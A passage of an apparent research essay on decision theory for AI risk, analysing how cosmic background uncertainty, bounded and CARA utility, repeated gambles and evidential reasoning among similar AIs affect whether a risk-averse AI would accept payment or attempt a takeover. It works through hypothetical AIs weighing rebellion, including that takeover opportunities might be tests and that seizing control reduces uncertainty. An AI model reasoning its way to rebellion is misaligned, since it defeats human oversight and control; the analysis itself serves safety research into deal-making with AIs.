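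The prior has a weak basis. Vardanyan and colleagues derive it from rough facts, such as that the universe is not empty and is older than its oldest stars. These facts rule out strong curvature, but the tail depends on how the prior spreads probability over values close to zero, which they don't constrain. Their alternative prior makes every order of magnitude of curvature equally likely, which gives a density proportional to 1/V and an even heavier tail. They have to cut this prior off at a curvature of 10^(−5), because otherwise its total probability would be infinite.

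However, the conclusion does not depend on either prior. In the inflationary formula, volume grows as e^(3N), so the tail of V is as thin as an exponential only if the probability that N exceeds n falls at least as fast as e^(−c·e^(3n)), for some constant c. It is hard to imagine evidence about inflation that would justify such confidence. Even a bell curve over N gives V a heavier tail than an exponential. A known maximum size would remove the tail, but Tarsney knows of no cosmologist who has proposed one.

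### What current measurements show

The latest measurements of curvature are close to zero, the value for a flat universe, but lean slightly towards an open one. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines maps of galaxies and quasars from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. It reports Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard errors above zero. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), which adds data from the South Pole Telescope to a similar combination, reports 0.0027 ± 0.0012.

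Whether the measurements favour an open or a closed universe depends on which data researchers use and how they analyse them. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a preference of about 2.4 standard errors for an open universe, but notes that it drops below 2 with another treatment of the microwave background. In *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025), the microwave background alone favours a slightly closed universe, with Ω_K around −0.009, and adding the DESI data moves the estimate back towards flat. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, avoid the microwave background and get Ω_K values between 0.22 and 0.33 from three samples of supernovae. Both the values and their error bars are about a hundred times as large as DESI's. When they drop the nearer supernovae, one of the three values becomes negative.

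None of this shows whether the universe is finite, but it makes a small universe unlikely. If Ω_K were −0.001, almost three standard errors below the estimate in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, the universe would still have about 4,500 times the volume of the observable part. Better telescopes will not reveal much about the upper tail of possible sizes, because Vardanyan and colleagues calculate that local fluctuations make a curvature below about 10^(−4) in magnitude impossible to distinguish from zero.

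### Two arguments from ignorance

Tarsney has two more arguments for large tails, neither of which relies on astronomy. The first is that, with thin tails, as totals became more extreme an agent would have to be increasingly confident that one total is likelier than another that differs by a single life. He thinks it absurd to find a total of about −19 trillion lives vastly more probable than a total one life lower, since we have no evidence that could distinguish them.

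The example is weaker than it looks. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of 10^9 lives, the first total is only 1.00002 times as likely as the second. The ratio reaches 2 only at about 7 × 10^17 lives, or 700 million standard deviations, below the centre. He is right that nobody has grounds for such confidence that far from the centre. But this matters only for dominance, since the bounded agent in the earlier worked example became nearly risk-neutral with a normal background.

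The other argument is that uncertainty about the right distribution produces large tails by itself. An agent that is unsure which of several distributions is correct should average them, and the one with the heaviest tail dominates the average far enough out. Any credence in a large-tailed model is therefore enough to give the average large tails.

Even a tiny credence in a distribution with heavier tails limits how cautious the agent can be. Suppose an agent is almost sure that the background is normal with standard deviation σ, but gives a one-in-a-million credence to a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10σ. The density of the mixture changes by a proportion of at most about 5/σ per life, so the agent can be no more cautious about local payoffs than a CARA agent with α of about 5/σ. Lowering the credence to 10^(−100) only raises this limit to about 21/σ. But this gives no reason to think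 that σ is large, because almost all of the probability still follows the original normal distribution.

An agent could also give large-tailed models no credence. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, points out that being open to every outcome is less demanding than being open to every probability distribution over outcomes. So it may be reasonable to think that any total is possible while giving some distributions a probability of zero. This is a fair reply to the argument in the abstract, but it is harder to defend for the size of the universe, because inflation is a leading theory and easily allows vast sizes.

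### Why suffering has to be possible

The results require that average welfare could be negative and that the universe has no known limit on its size. Suppose instead that the AI knows background welfare cannot be negative, and it can take the Basic Gamble, which might lead to a death. If the AI does nothing, total welfare is certain to be at least zero. If it gambles, total welfare might fall below zero, so the gamble cannot dominate doing nothing, however widely background welfare might vary. A known minimum of −10^30 would rule out dominance in the same way.

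Tarsney says the assumption that average welfare could be positive or negative is unassailable. Wild animals are one reason to agree, since many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost at once, and those lives may contain more suffering than happiness. Wilkinson expects advanced civilizations to do better than chance at making their descendants happy, which would shift probability towards positive values but wouldn't remove the negative tail. If average welfare has a 1% chance of being negative, a very large negative total may be 99 times less likely than an equally large positive one, but both tails still fall off at the same rate.

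### Whether anyone else is out there

Even a large universe could be nearly empty. In 1950, Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations when there are so many stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from ignoring how uncertain estimates of the number of civilizations are. Suppose the expected number of other civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe is either a million or one in a million, with equal probability. The average is about 500,000, but there is about a 50% chance that we are alone in that region.

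Sandberg and colleagues find that we were not unlikely to be alone in the observable universe even before considering that we have seen nobody else, and that there is a substantial probability that we are alone once this is taken into account. This makes a narrow background more plausible, but only to a limited extent. If there is one civilization per million observable universes, a universe 4,500 times the size of the observable one would have about a 0.5% chance of containing another civilization, but one 10^89 times the size would contain about 10^83. Planets with animals but no civilization would also send no signals, so we can infer little about them from the lack of signals.

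### The value of humanity's own future

Wilkinson argues that we may be so uncertain about the future of life from Earth that its value has no expectation. He models the distant future as a set of isolated clusters of life, which might be planets or galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters move apart until no disaster in one can reach the others. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the sum of the clusters' lifespans has no finite expectation.

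To turn this into value, he supposes that an average year of a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. He then replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, which he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a/(b + |v|^(3/2))

Here v is the value of the future, and a and b are positive constants. The good half of this distribution contributes infinity to the expectation and the bad half contributes minus infinity, so the expectation is undefined. It is also undefined for any mixture that includes the Aquila game, whatever the game's probability.

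Tarsney thinks that the speed of light and the heat death of the universe put fairly hard limits on how large a civilization can grow and how long it can last. Wilkinson replies that endless growth may be impossible, but we don't know that it is. Our descendants might find a way to create new universes. His case therefore relies on the same reasoning as the mixture argument, and on a more speculative model than inflation.

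If Wilkinson is right, an AI that maximizes expected welfare cannot rank any of its options, while an AI with bounded utility can, because the expectation of a bounded quantity always exists. Wilkinson presents this as a surprising argument for risk-sensitive theories, but doesn't think it forces us to accept one. He instead proposes ignoring the best and worst outcomes, cutting off equal probability at each end, and taking the value the expectation approaches as the cuts shrink to nothing. For the Aquila game, this value is zero. But the method also implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance that it happens is worth more than any finite benefit to people today.

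A takeover would change humanity's future, so for an AI considering one, that future is mostly part of the local payoff. The Aquila game therefore adds to the background uncertainty only for smaller decisions, or if other civilizations have similar futures.

### If the universe is infinite

Vardanyan and colleagues put the probability that the universe is infinite between 67% and 98%, depending on the prior. These figures are probably too high, because they count any universe with a curvature below 10^(−5) as flat, and so as infinite. A closed universe with that curvature would be finite, with more than four million times the volume of the observable part. But an infinite universe is a serious possibility, and the slight lean towards an open universe also supports this possibility.

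If life is spread throughout an infinite universe, total welfare may be undefined. Suppose there are infinitely many beings with a welfare of 2 and infinitely many with a welfare of −1. Pairing each happy being with one unhappy being gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which grows without limit. Grouping each happy being with three unhappy ones gives −1 − 1 − 1 − ..., which falls without limit. Both groupings include everyone, so neither sum has a better claim to be the total. A utility function over total welfare then has no input, whether or not it is bounded.

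Tarsney admits that this complicates his argument, and offers a partial solution. He treats a mixture of infinite happiness and infinite suffering as a special outcome that is neither better nor worse than any finite total. An agent's choice presumably doesn't change the probability that the universe is infinite, so this outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does, and dominance depends only on the finite cases. An AI with bounded utility could do much the same by giving the special outcome a fixed utility, which would add the same amount to every option's expected utility.

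The drawback is that an AI that was 98% sure the universe is infinite would base all its decisions on the 2% chance that it is finite. It would also have to accept that saving a billion people does not make an infinite universe any better. Tarsney himself finds this way of valuing infinite worlds deeply unsatisfying. A better theory might compare two infinite worlds place by place and add up the differences, so that saving people counts as an improvement. But if utility then depended only on those differences, the background would cancel out and could no longer make the AI risk-neutral. No theory is generally accepted, although Wilkinson thinks the problems are solvable. All estimates of the background's width therefore apply only if the universe is finite, or if some theory gives infinite universes totals that behave like finite ones.

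### What an AI could seize

Let the prize in a takeover be Bostrom's 10^52 lives, with a 50% chance of success, and let failure yield nothing. The AI has the normal-curve utility function from the earlier worked example, the background is normal and centred on zero, and humans are certain to pay what they promise. The smallest payment that the AI accepts depends on what else the universe contains:

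| Assumption about the rest of the universe | Standard deviation of the background (lives) | Price of cooperation, as a share of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spread of only 10^9 lives | 10^9 | 7 × 10^(−44) |
| No life elsewhere, but uncertainty about Earth's past insects | 4 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^(−31) |
| One other civilization with 10^52 lives, equally likely to be good or bad | 10^52 | 44% |
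| 100 such civilizations, independent of each other | 10^53 | 49.9% |
| 10,000 such civilizations | 10^54 | 50% |

In the first two cases the AI is easy to satisfy, at least if humans can promise it a tiny share of a good future. In the last two it is practically risk-neutral. A prize of 10^52 lives seems too large for any background to matter, but if life from Earth can reach that size, so can life from elsewhere. About a hundred such civilizations anywhere in the universe are enough to make the AI want nearly half of everything. (These figures assume that the AI's prospects tell it nothing about how the others turn out.)

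A real AI would not know which of these universes it was in. Suppose it gives a probability q to the second case and the rest to the last. Humans offer it 10^23 lives, which is 10^(−29) of the prize. In the nearly empty universe, this payment raises the AI's expected utility by 0.5 and rebellion raises it by 0.25. In the crowded universe, the payment achieves almost nothing, but rebellion raises expected utility by only 0.002. The AI therefore cooperates if

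0.5q > 0.25q + 0.002(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 0.8%. Small universes count for more because that is where the AI can make a large difference to its own utility. Making the crowded universe larger strengthens the effect. With a standard deviation of 10^60 lives, the AI cooperates even if q is only one in 100 million.

So the background makes this AI risk-neutral about a takeover only if the AI is nearly certain that the universe is not small and empty. Given what Sandberg and colleagues found, a credence below 1% in a small, empty universe would be hard to justify. The earlier dominance thresholds assumed a Laplace background, which has no separate narrow peak of this kind. With such a peak, an interquartile range of 10^52 lives no longer shows that a cautious AI has to gamble.

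The AI's caution depends on where its utility curve rises. If the curve rises around 10^40 lives instead of around zero, the AI would rebel, because giving it 10^23 lives makes no noticeable difference to its utility even in an empty universe, while a successful takeover raises its utility to the maximum.

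## Repeated gambles and distant agents who choose alike

An agent that faces the same kind of choice often enough can also become nearly risk-neutral, even without any uncertainty about welfare it cannot affect. Suppose it must choose a hundred times between one unit for sure and a 50% chance of three, and the gambles are independent. Always taking the sure unit yields 100 units, while always gambling yields 150 on average and less than 100 only if 33 or fewer gambles succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Many agents that would take the sure unit in a single choice therefore prefer to gamble all hundred times.

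The table compares the two policies, assuming that there is no other welfare.

| Utility function | One choice | A hundred choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square root | Sure unit | Gamble (from two choices on) |
| S-shaped, w/(1 + \|w\|) | Sure unit | Gamble (from five choices on) |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | Gamble | Gamble |
| CARA, α = 1 | Sure unit | Sure unit |
| Normal curve, Φ(w) | Sure unit | Sure unit |

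All of these functions except the square root have a ceiling, so a ceiling is not enough to keep an agent cautious. How fast utility approaches the ceiling also matters. An agent that gambles n times has a 2^(−n) chance of losing every gamble and getting nothing. With α = 1, n sure units bring a CARA agent to within e^(−n) of its ceiling. That gap is smaller than 2^(−n), so the risk of total failure outweighs anything the gambles could add. The normal curve approaches its ceiling even faster. The S-shaped function is still 1/(1 + n) short of its ceiling, so the agent has plenty to gain from gambling.

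### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The single bet matches the one-or-three choice with $100 as the unit, because an agent that gives up a sure unit to gamble ends up either two units ahead or one behind. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy of large numbers.

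Samuelson's proof assumes that the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, he would rather skip the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at all those levels must therefore also refuse the hundred.

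CARA agents always meet Samuelson's assumption, because the welfare they already have doesn't affect their choices. With α = 1, the agent values the hundred gambles the same as a guaranteed gain of only about 64 units. Nearly all of the expected gap between the agent's utility and its upper bound comes from cases in which ten or fewer gambles succeed, which have a total probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−17).

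The square-root and S-shaped agents don't meet the assumption because they refuse the gamble only when total welfare is near zero, and a few more units of welfare would lead them to accept it. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and common. But more bets can mean larger losses. According to *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024), agents who become less risk-averse as they get richer need more wealth to accept a longer series.

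### From the policy to the single choice

Zhao argues that our preferences between policies should guide our single choices. The choices in a series need not be identical, but they must be independent, and no single choice may have stakes that swamp the rest. Given enough such choices, all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents prefer the policy of always maximizing expected value. Zhao then argues that people should stick to the plan they prefer for their whole lives, which philosophers call resolute choice. They should also follow the rule they would want everyone to follow, because someone who plays safe while wanting everyone else to gamble is claiming an exemption without grounds.

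Zhao counts an agent as extraordinarily risk-averse if its utility falls exponentially or faster as losses grow, as a CARA agent's does. This definition leaves out some very cautious agents, such as the normal-curve agent, which prefers the sure units however many choices it faces. It isn't counted because its utility has a floor.

Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, denies that the merits of accepting a whole series of bets carry over to accepting a single one. When Samuelson's colleague reaches the last of the 100 bets, he prefers to refuse it. Knowing this, he has no reason to accept the 99th either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier bet. He may hope that his later selves will accept their bets, but he can't choose for them. He therefore refuses every bet, although he would have preferred to accept them all. Stefánsson compares this to a tragedy of the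 commons, in which everyone acts rationally and everyone ends up worse off.

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) agrees that people who reason backwards from a known last bet will refuse every bet. But we rarely know which bet will be the last, and Thoma argues that resolute people who consider their lives as a whole will be nearly risk-neutral about small gambles. Thoma presents this as a problem for Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which was supposed to justify everyday caution.

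The dispute matters less for an AI that maximizes expected utility over total welfare. Such an AI can't have the colleague's preferences, and it never has to act against its current preferences to carry out its best plan. For example, if the S-shaped agent has already gained ten units, it will prefer to gamble on its last choice. Stefánsson also accepts that other risks can matter in this way. *Longtermism and social risk-taking* argues that, because of the other risks society will face, a social planner should favour some policies that would be too risky in isolation.

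Even so, an agent may not face enough of these choices for repetition to make the gamble preferable. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares a donation that is certain to cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent with square-root utility prefers the safe donation unless it will make the choice more than 2,540 times. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of 1 + w needs at least 5,060 repetitions to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson also claims that the gamble must eventually win for any agent whose absolute risk aversion always rises or always falls with welfare. This claim is too strong, because the normal-curve agent never switches to the gamble even though its risk aversion always rises.

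Wilkinson's most important exception is for decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to start a war. An agent may face only one such decision, and smaller gambles can't average out the risk. Zhao concedes this point. An attempt to take over the universe is an extreme example, so an AI's other decisions give it little reason to be risk-neutral about a takeover. But if the universe is large enough, many other AIs may face the same decision.

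### Choosing for distant agents

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) uses this possibility to argue for risk-neutrality. The argument starts from evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges each option by what would probably be true if they chose it. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the choice would cause.

The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing in it if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

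Now suppose that many distant agents resemble you and face a choice like yours. If you gamble, that is evidence that they gamble too. Your choice doesn't affect them, but evidential decision theory tells you to compare the worlds in which you would probably find yourself, including what those agents do. You should therefore evaluate a single gamble as if it were a long series of gambles. This requires three main premises:

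- Evidential decision theory is correct.
- There are enough agents whose choices resemble yours.
- The outcomes of their gambles are sufficiently independent of one another.

Wilkinson also assumes that welfare counts equally wherever it occurs, which is already part of caring about total welfare.

The resemblance can be weak. Suppose a million agents face the one-or-three choice, and 51% of them gamble if you do, but only 49% if you don't. Total welfare averages 1,255,000 units if you gamble and 1,245,000 if you don't, with a standard deviation of about 1,100 in each case. Total welfare is therefore almost certain to be higher if you gamble.

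One objection is that your evidence about the others comes from your inclination to gamble, so making the choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also respond to their inclinations in similar ways, and you learn how you respond only by choosing. There may be agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do. Wilkinson thinks they are probably a minority, because the people we know don't behave like that. If they were the majority, the argument would support the safe option.

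According to causal decision theory, your choice has no effect on what the distant agents do. Their gambles are then part of the background and may add to your uncertainty about it, but you are still choosing between one unit and a 50% chance of three. Someone unsure which theory is right may still have to take evidential decision theory seriously. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually follow it even if they think causal decision theory is considerably more likely to be true. The existence of many similar agents makes the stakes much higher if the evidential theory is right.

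### What similar AIs would demand

We can apply the argument to a takeover. Suppose n distant AIs all make the same choice, and there is no other welfare. Each AI can rebel or cooperate. Rebelling has an independent 50% chance of securing 10^52 good lives and otherwise secures nothing. An AI that cooperates is guaranteed a fixed number of good lives in return. The table shows the smallest guaranteed number per AI that would make them all cooperate if they follow evidential decision theory.

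| Number of similar AIs | S-shaped | CARA, α = 1 | Normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 102 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 5 × 10^51 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The S-shaped AI is easy to satisfy if it is alone, but with 200 similar AIs it demands half the universe, as a risk-neutral AI would. It is willing to rebel because there is almost no chance that all 200 rebellions would fail. The CARA AI demands the same amount in both cases, as we would expect from Samuelson's result. The normal-curve AI demands less when there are 200, because the small amounts given to each AI together bring it very close to its maximum utility.

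For the normal-curve AI, similar agents can undo the effect of background uncertainty. Suppose its background is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The AI gambles in a single one-or-three choice, but it takes the sure units if its choice also determines what 99 other agents do. The stakes are then a hundred times as large, so the background is no longer wide in comparison. With a standard deviation of 100, the AI gambles in both cases.

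The smallest guarantee the S-shaped AI would accept instead of rebelling depends heavily on the rebellions' outcomes being independent. Suppose it gives a 1% credence to some fact that would make every rebellion fail, such as that apparent opportunities to take over are always tests. With 200 AIs, that guarantee then falls from half the universe to about half a life each, because there is now a 1% chance that all of them end up with nothing.

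Wilkinson allows for some dependence between outcomes, because a version of the law of large numbers still holds if the dependence fades with distance. That condition is reasonable for local luck, but dependence due to a general fact about AI or the laws of nature would not fade with distance. Similarly, Zhao excludes uncertainty about which moral theory is true because the answer is the same on every occasion.

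An AI also has similar agents much nearer to it. Forethought notes that developers can run many instances of a model from one set of weights. Those instances would probably choose alike, but their rebellions would not be independent gambles if they were competing for the same universe.

### Infinitely many similar agents

Wilkinson thinks that even CARA agents must give up their caution if there are infinitely many similar agents. Total welfare may then be infinite or undefined, so he counts one world as better than another if, whatever point we start from, it contains more welfare within every large enough region around that point. If infinitely many agents face independent one-or-three choices, the world in which they all gamble is better with probability 1. The CARA agent played safe in the finite case because of a tiny chance that nearly all the gambles would fail, and that chance is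 zero in the infinite case.

As Zhao points out, probability 1 is not quite certainty, because every gamble could still fail. A more serious problem is that a CARA function can only be applied to a total, so Wilkinson has to give the agent another way to compare infinite worlds. If the AI instead ignores those worlds, as in Tarsney's partial solution, an AI with a CARA function still refuses the gambles.

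Wilkinson concludes that even a credence of 0.001 in infinitely many similar agents is enough to make an evidentialist risk-neutral. But he grants that an agent with bounded utility can refuse to let a chance of infinite gain outweigh a likely finite loss. He considers this refusal implausible when the chance is as high as 10%, because it would lead to bizarre choices in other cases. That is a reason to doubt such an agent's wisdom, but an AI could still have those preferences.

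## Agents whose choices the background does not change

CARA agents stay cautious however often they repeat a gamble, and they can also stay cautious however little they know about the rest of the universe. If the background B is independent of the local payoff x, a CARA agent's expected utility is

E[1 − e^(−α(x+B))] = 1 − e^(−αx) × M, where M = E[e^(−αB)]

If the payoff is uncertain, the expected value of e^(−αx) replaces e^(−αx). M is positive and the same for every option, so it changes the size of the expected utilities but not their order. With α = 1, the sure unit has an expected utility of 1 − 0.368M, and a 50% chance of three units has an expected utility of 1 − 0.525M, so the agent takes the sure unit whatever M is. If the background is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, M is e^5000 and the agent still takes the sure unit, whereas an agent with the normal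 curve would gamble.

Forethought considers this a great advantage in training. Developers can check whether an AI chose correctly without knowing how much wealth it has or expects to receive, or whether it counts the wealth of other instances as its own.

### Why a floor and a ceiling rule this out

Suppose an agent ranks gambles in the same way whatever fixed amount b of background welfare there is. Then u(x + b) and u(x) must represent the same preferences about the local payoff x. Two utility functions do this only if we can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant:

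u(x + b) = c + k × u(x)

Here c and k may depend on b but not on x. Differentiating once gives u′(x + b) = k × u′(x), and differentiating again gives u″(x + b) = k × u″(x). Dividing the second equation by the first removes k, so the agent's absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, is the same at x + b as at x. Since b can be any amount, absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of welfare.

Only three kinds of smooth, increasing function have this property. If absolute risk aversion is zero, utility is linear and has no bounds. If it is positive, the slope shrinks by a constant proportion with each added unit of welfare. This gives the CARA function, which has a ceiling but no floor. If it is negative, the slope grows by a constant proportion, the agent is always risk-seeking, and utility has a floor but no ceiling. So if a utility function has both a floor and a ceiling over all levels of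 welfare, some background will change some of the agent's choices.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes it as well known that an expected utility maximizer must be CARA to ignore independent background risks, and proves how agents that don't maximize expected utility can also ignore them. Such an agent can value a gamble at a weighted average of the sure amounts that different CARA agents would consider equally good. For example, a CARA agent with α = 1 considers a 50% chance of three units as good as 0.64 units for sure, and one with α = 0.1 considers it as good as 1.39. An agent that weighted the two figures equally would value the gamble at 1.02 units and narrowly prefer it to one unit for sure. Forethought's claim that only CARA and risk-neutral agents ignore background risk is therefore true only within expected utility theory.

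### When the background's tails are too heavy

M is finite only if the probability of very bad backgrounds falls fast enough as they get worse. With a Laplace background centred on zero, the density at −b falls as e^(−b/λ), while the agent's loss grows as e^(αb). Their product is proportional to e^(−b(1/λ − α)), which has a finite integral only if α is below 1/λ. In that case M is 1/(1 − α²λ²). If α is 1/λ or higher, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent can't rank them.

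The agent can therefore keep its original level of caution only if that level was low. If the interquartile range is 10^9 lives, which Tarsney considers conservative, α must be below about 1.4 × 10^(−9) per life. An agent this close to risk-neutral would give up only about 0.0002 of a life to swap a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people for a certainty of saving 500. Stochastic dominance sets the same limit on other agents' caution.

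The tails are even heavier with a Cauchy background, or one that follows the astronomer's prior and allows negative totals, because the density falls only as a power of b. The exponential e^(αb) eventually outgrows any power, so M is infinite for every CARA agent. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in such a distribution makes M infinite. A risk-neutral agent's expected utility is undefined with a Cauchy background, because the Cauchy distribution has no mean.

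If the background is Laplace with a scale of 100, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure unit, so taking the sure unit violates almost every theory of rational choice. This applies even to a CARA agent with α = 1, which might argue that it doesn't need M because it would prefer the sure unit at every possible level of the background.

CARA agents stay cautious if the background has normal tails, because M is then finite for every α. They also stay cautious if they know that total welfare has a minimum, even one as low as −10^30. Neither assumption is easy to defend, given how little we know about the size of the universe.

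Developers could instead make utility constant for all totals below some level, such as −1,000. Every expectation would then be finite, but utility would be bounded on both sides, so the background could affect the agent's choices. The table shows how an agent with α = 1 chooses between one unit for certain and a 50% chance of three units.

| Background, centred on zero | CARA | CARA with a utility floor at −1,000 |
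| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sure unit | Sure unit |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | Sure unit | Sure unit |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | Sure unit | Gamble |
| Laplace, scale 100 | No ranking | Gamble |
| Cauchy, scale 100 | No ranking | Gamble |

In the last three rows, the agent with a floor cares almost entirely about totals just above −1,000, where its utility curve is steepest. The background's density changes slowly there, so the agent gambles. Real AIs could only approximate the CARA formula, and an AI whose concern levelled off at extreme losses would behave the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

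### Caring about one's own difference

The background also does not change the choices of an agent that does not care about it. Suppose an AI's utility depends only on the local payoff, meaning the difference the AI makes. Its utility can have both a floor and a ceiling, and the AI can be satisfied with few resources in a universe of any size.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that such an agent is not purely benevolent. A benevolent agent wants the world to be better, whereas this one wants to have made it better. They show how the two can conflict with an example in which a fair coin determines how much good there is. The table uses their example, with one figure that they leave open set to 25:

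| Option | Total if heads | Total if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

An agent that maximizes the expected square root of the difference it makes chooses A, because the square root of 10 is 3.16 and half the square root of 25 is only 2.5. But A leads to a total of 10 or 20 with equal probability, and B leads to 10 or 25 with equal probability. B therefore stochastically dominates A, even without heavy tails or vast populations, and anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

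Several agents with this attitude can also do worse together than they need to. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain, while causing a slight harm, or take a 50% chance of saving four lives without causing it. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both men dislike risk in the difference they make, both choose the certain option, and together they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both had gambled, they would have been certain to save four lives without the harm. Instances of an AI model could easily make the same mistake. The problem disappears if the members of a group care about the difference they make together, but then it is hard to say why the group should not include everyone.

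Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who have these preferences may want their own lives to be meaningful, and don't conclude that the preferences are immoral. A developer might also accept an AI that is less than perfectly benevolent if it is easier to restrain.

A more practical difficulty is that the difference the AI makes depends on what would have happened if it had done nothing. If the AI already runs hospitals and power stations, doing nothing might be a disaster. Compared with that, an ordinary day's work would save thousands of lives, which could take a bounded utility function almost to its ceiling. Any further good the AI did would then add little to its utility.

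An AI could instead care only about the total welfare in some limited region, such as the Earth during this century. It would have no interest in filling distant galaxies with happy beings, although it might want their resources for use on Earth. But it would still be uncertain about welfare within the region. If that uncertainty had a standard deviation of 10^9 lives, an AI with the normal curve would want about 670 million lives to give up a 50% chance of a much larger gain. Such an AI would also be indifferent to any harm it did outside the region.

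People often ignore background risk out of habit. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) models someone who judges a gamble without combining it with their other risks, because a single gamble is easier to think about. Mu and colleagues show that, under plausible background risk, nobody can dislike small favourable gambles, respect stochastic dominance and also take the background into account. People who refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 must therefore either violate stochastic dominance or ignore the background, and they may well be ignoring the background. An AI trained on isolated gambles might learn the same habit, but it would then stay cautious only if it never considered a gamble together with the rest of the universe.

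### Uncertainty that the choice shares with the background

Uncertainty about consciousness can make the background depend on the same facts as the local payoff. Suppose an AI faces a version of the one-or-three choice. It can help some people, which adds one unit of welfare for certain, or help some insects, which adds three units if insects are conscious and nothing if they aren't. The AI thinks both possibilities are equally likely.

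The choice of a CARA agent with α = 1 now depends on the background. Insects elsewhere have zero welfare if insects are not conscious. If their total welfare would be −20 if conscious, the agent helps the insects, because that raises welfare in the case it most wants to avoid. If it would be +20, the agent helps the people and places almost no value on helping the insects.

The agent with the normal curve helps the people in both versions, since three units make almost no difference to its utility when the total is near −20 or 20. This changes if the agent is also uncertain about other welfare that does not depend on whether insects are conscious. If that welfare is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the agent gains about 1.5 times as much from helping the insects as from helping the people. This is nearly the risk-neutral ratio, so the shared uncertainty hardly matters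 if the rest of the background is wide enough.

Plenty of uncertainty would probably remain. An AI that knew which beings were conscious and how good each kind of life was would still not know how many of each kind there were. If some kinds of life are good and others bad, total welfare could be far above or far below zero.

But the AI is probably more uncertain about the background if insects are conscious, because there are then far more beings whose welfare is unknown. Suppose the standard deviation is 1,000 if insects are conscious and 100 if they aren't. Helping the insects then adds only about a quarter as much to the AI's expected utility as helping the people does, although it has the higher expected welfare. Helping the insects matters only in a world with so much other welfare that three units hardly affect the AI's utility. So even an agent that is nearly risk-neutral about ordinary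 gambles can be strongly biased against options that help only if the universe contains a great deal of welfare or suffering.

### What a takeover would settle

A takeover can also reduce the uncertainty the AI faces. Forethought considers an AI that cares about the number of paperclips. Even the smallest purchase changes where people are and when, and so which children are conceived. Those children will take different jobs and start different companies, with unpredictable effects on the number of paperclips. So accepting a wage is also a gamble. An AI that controlled the world would no longer depend on what people did, which gives a risk-averse AI a reason to take over.

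To see how strong this reason is, let α be 0.01 and let a successful rebellion yield 1,000 paperclips. As before, the rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI is 51% confident of being paid x paperclips' worth if it cooperates. Without the extra uncertainty, it cooperates if

0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x) < 0.5 + 0.5e^(−10)

This holds when x is above about 392.95. Now add an independent random number of paperclips, Y, to every outcome except a successful rebellion, and let M stand for E[e^(−0.01Y)]. The condition becomes

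M × (0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x)) < 0.5M + 0.5e^(−10)

Dividing both sides by M changes only the last term, which becomes 0.5e^(−10)/M. As Y becomes more variable, M grows and this term shrinks towards zero. In that limit, x needs to be only 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18, so the AI wants at most 0.23 of a paperclip more. The uncertainty makes cooperation and a failed rebellion worse by the same factor. The extra amount also shrinks as the prize grows.

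Forethought says this result holds for any distribution of Y, but M has to be finite. The chance of payment must also be the same however badly the future turns out. Most importantly, the result depends on using the CARA function.

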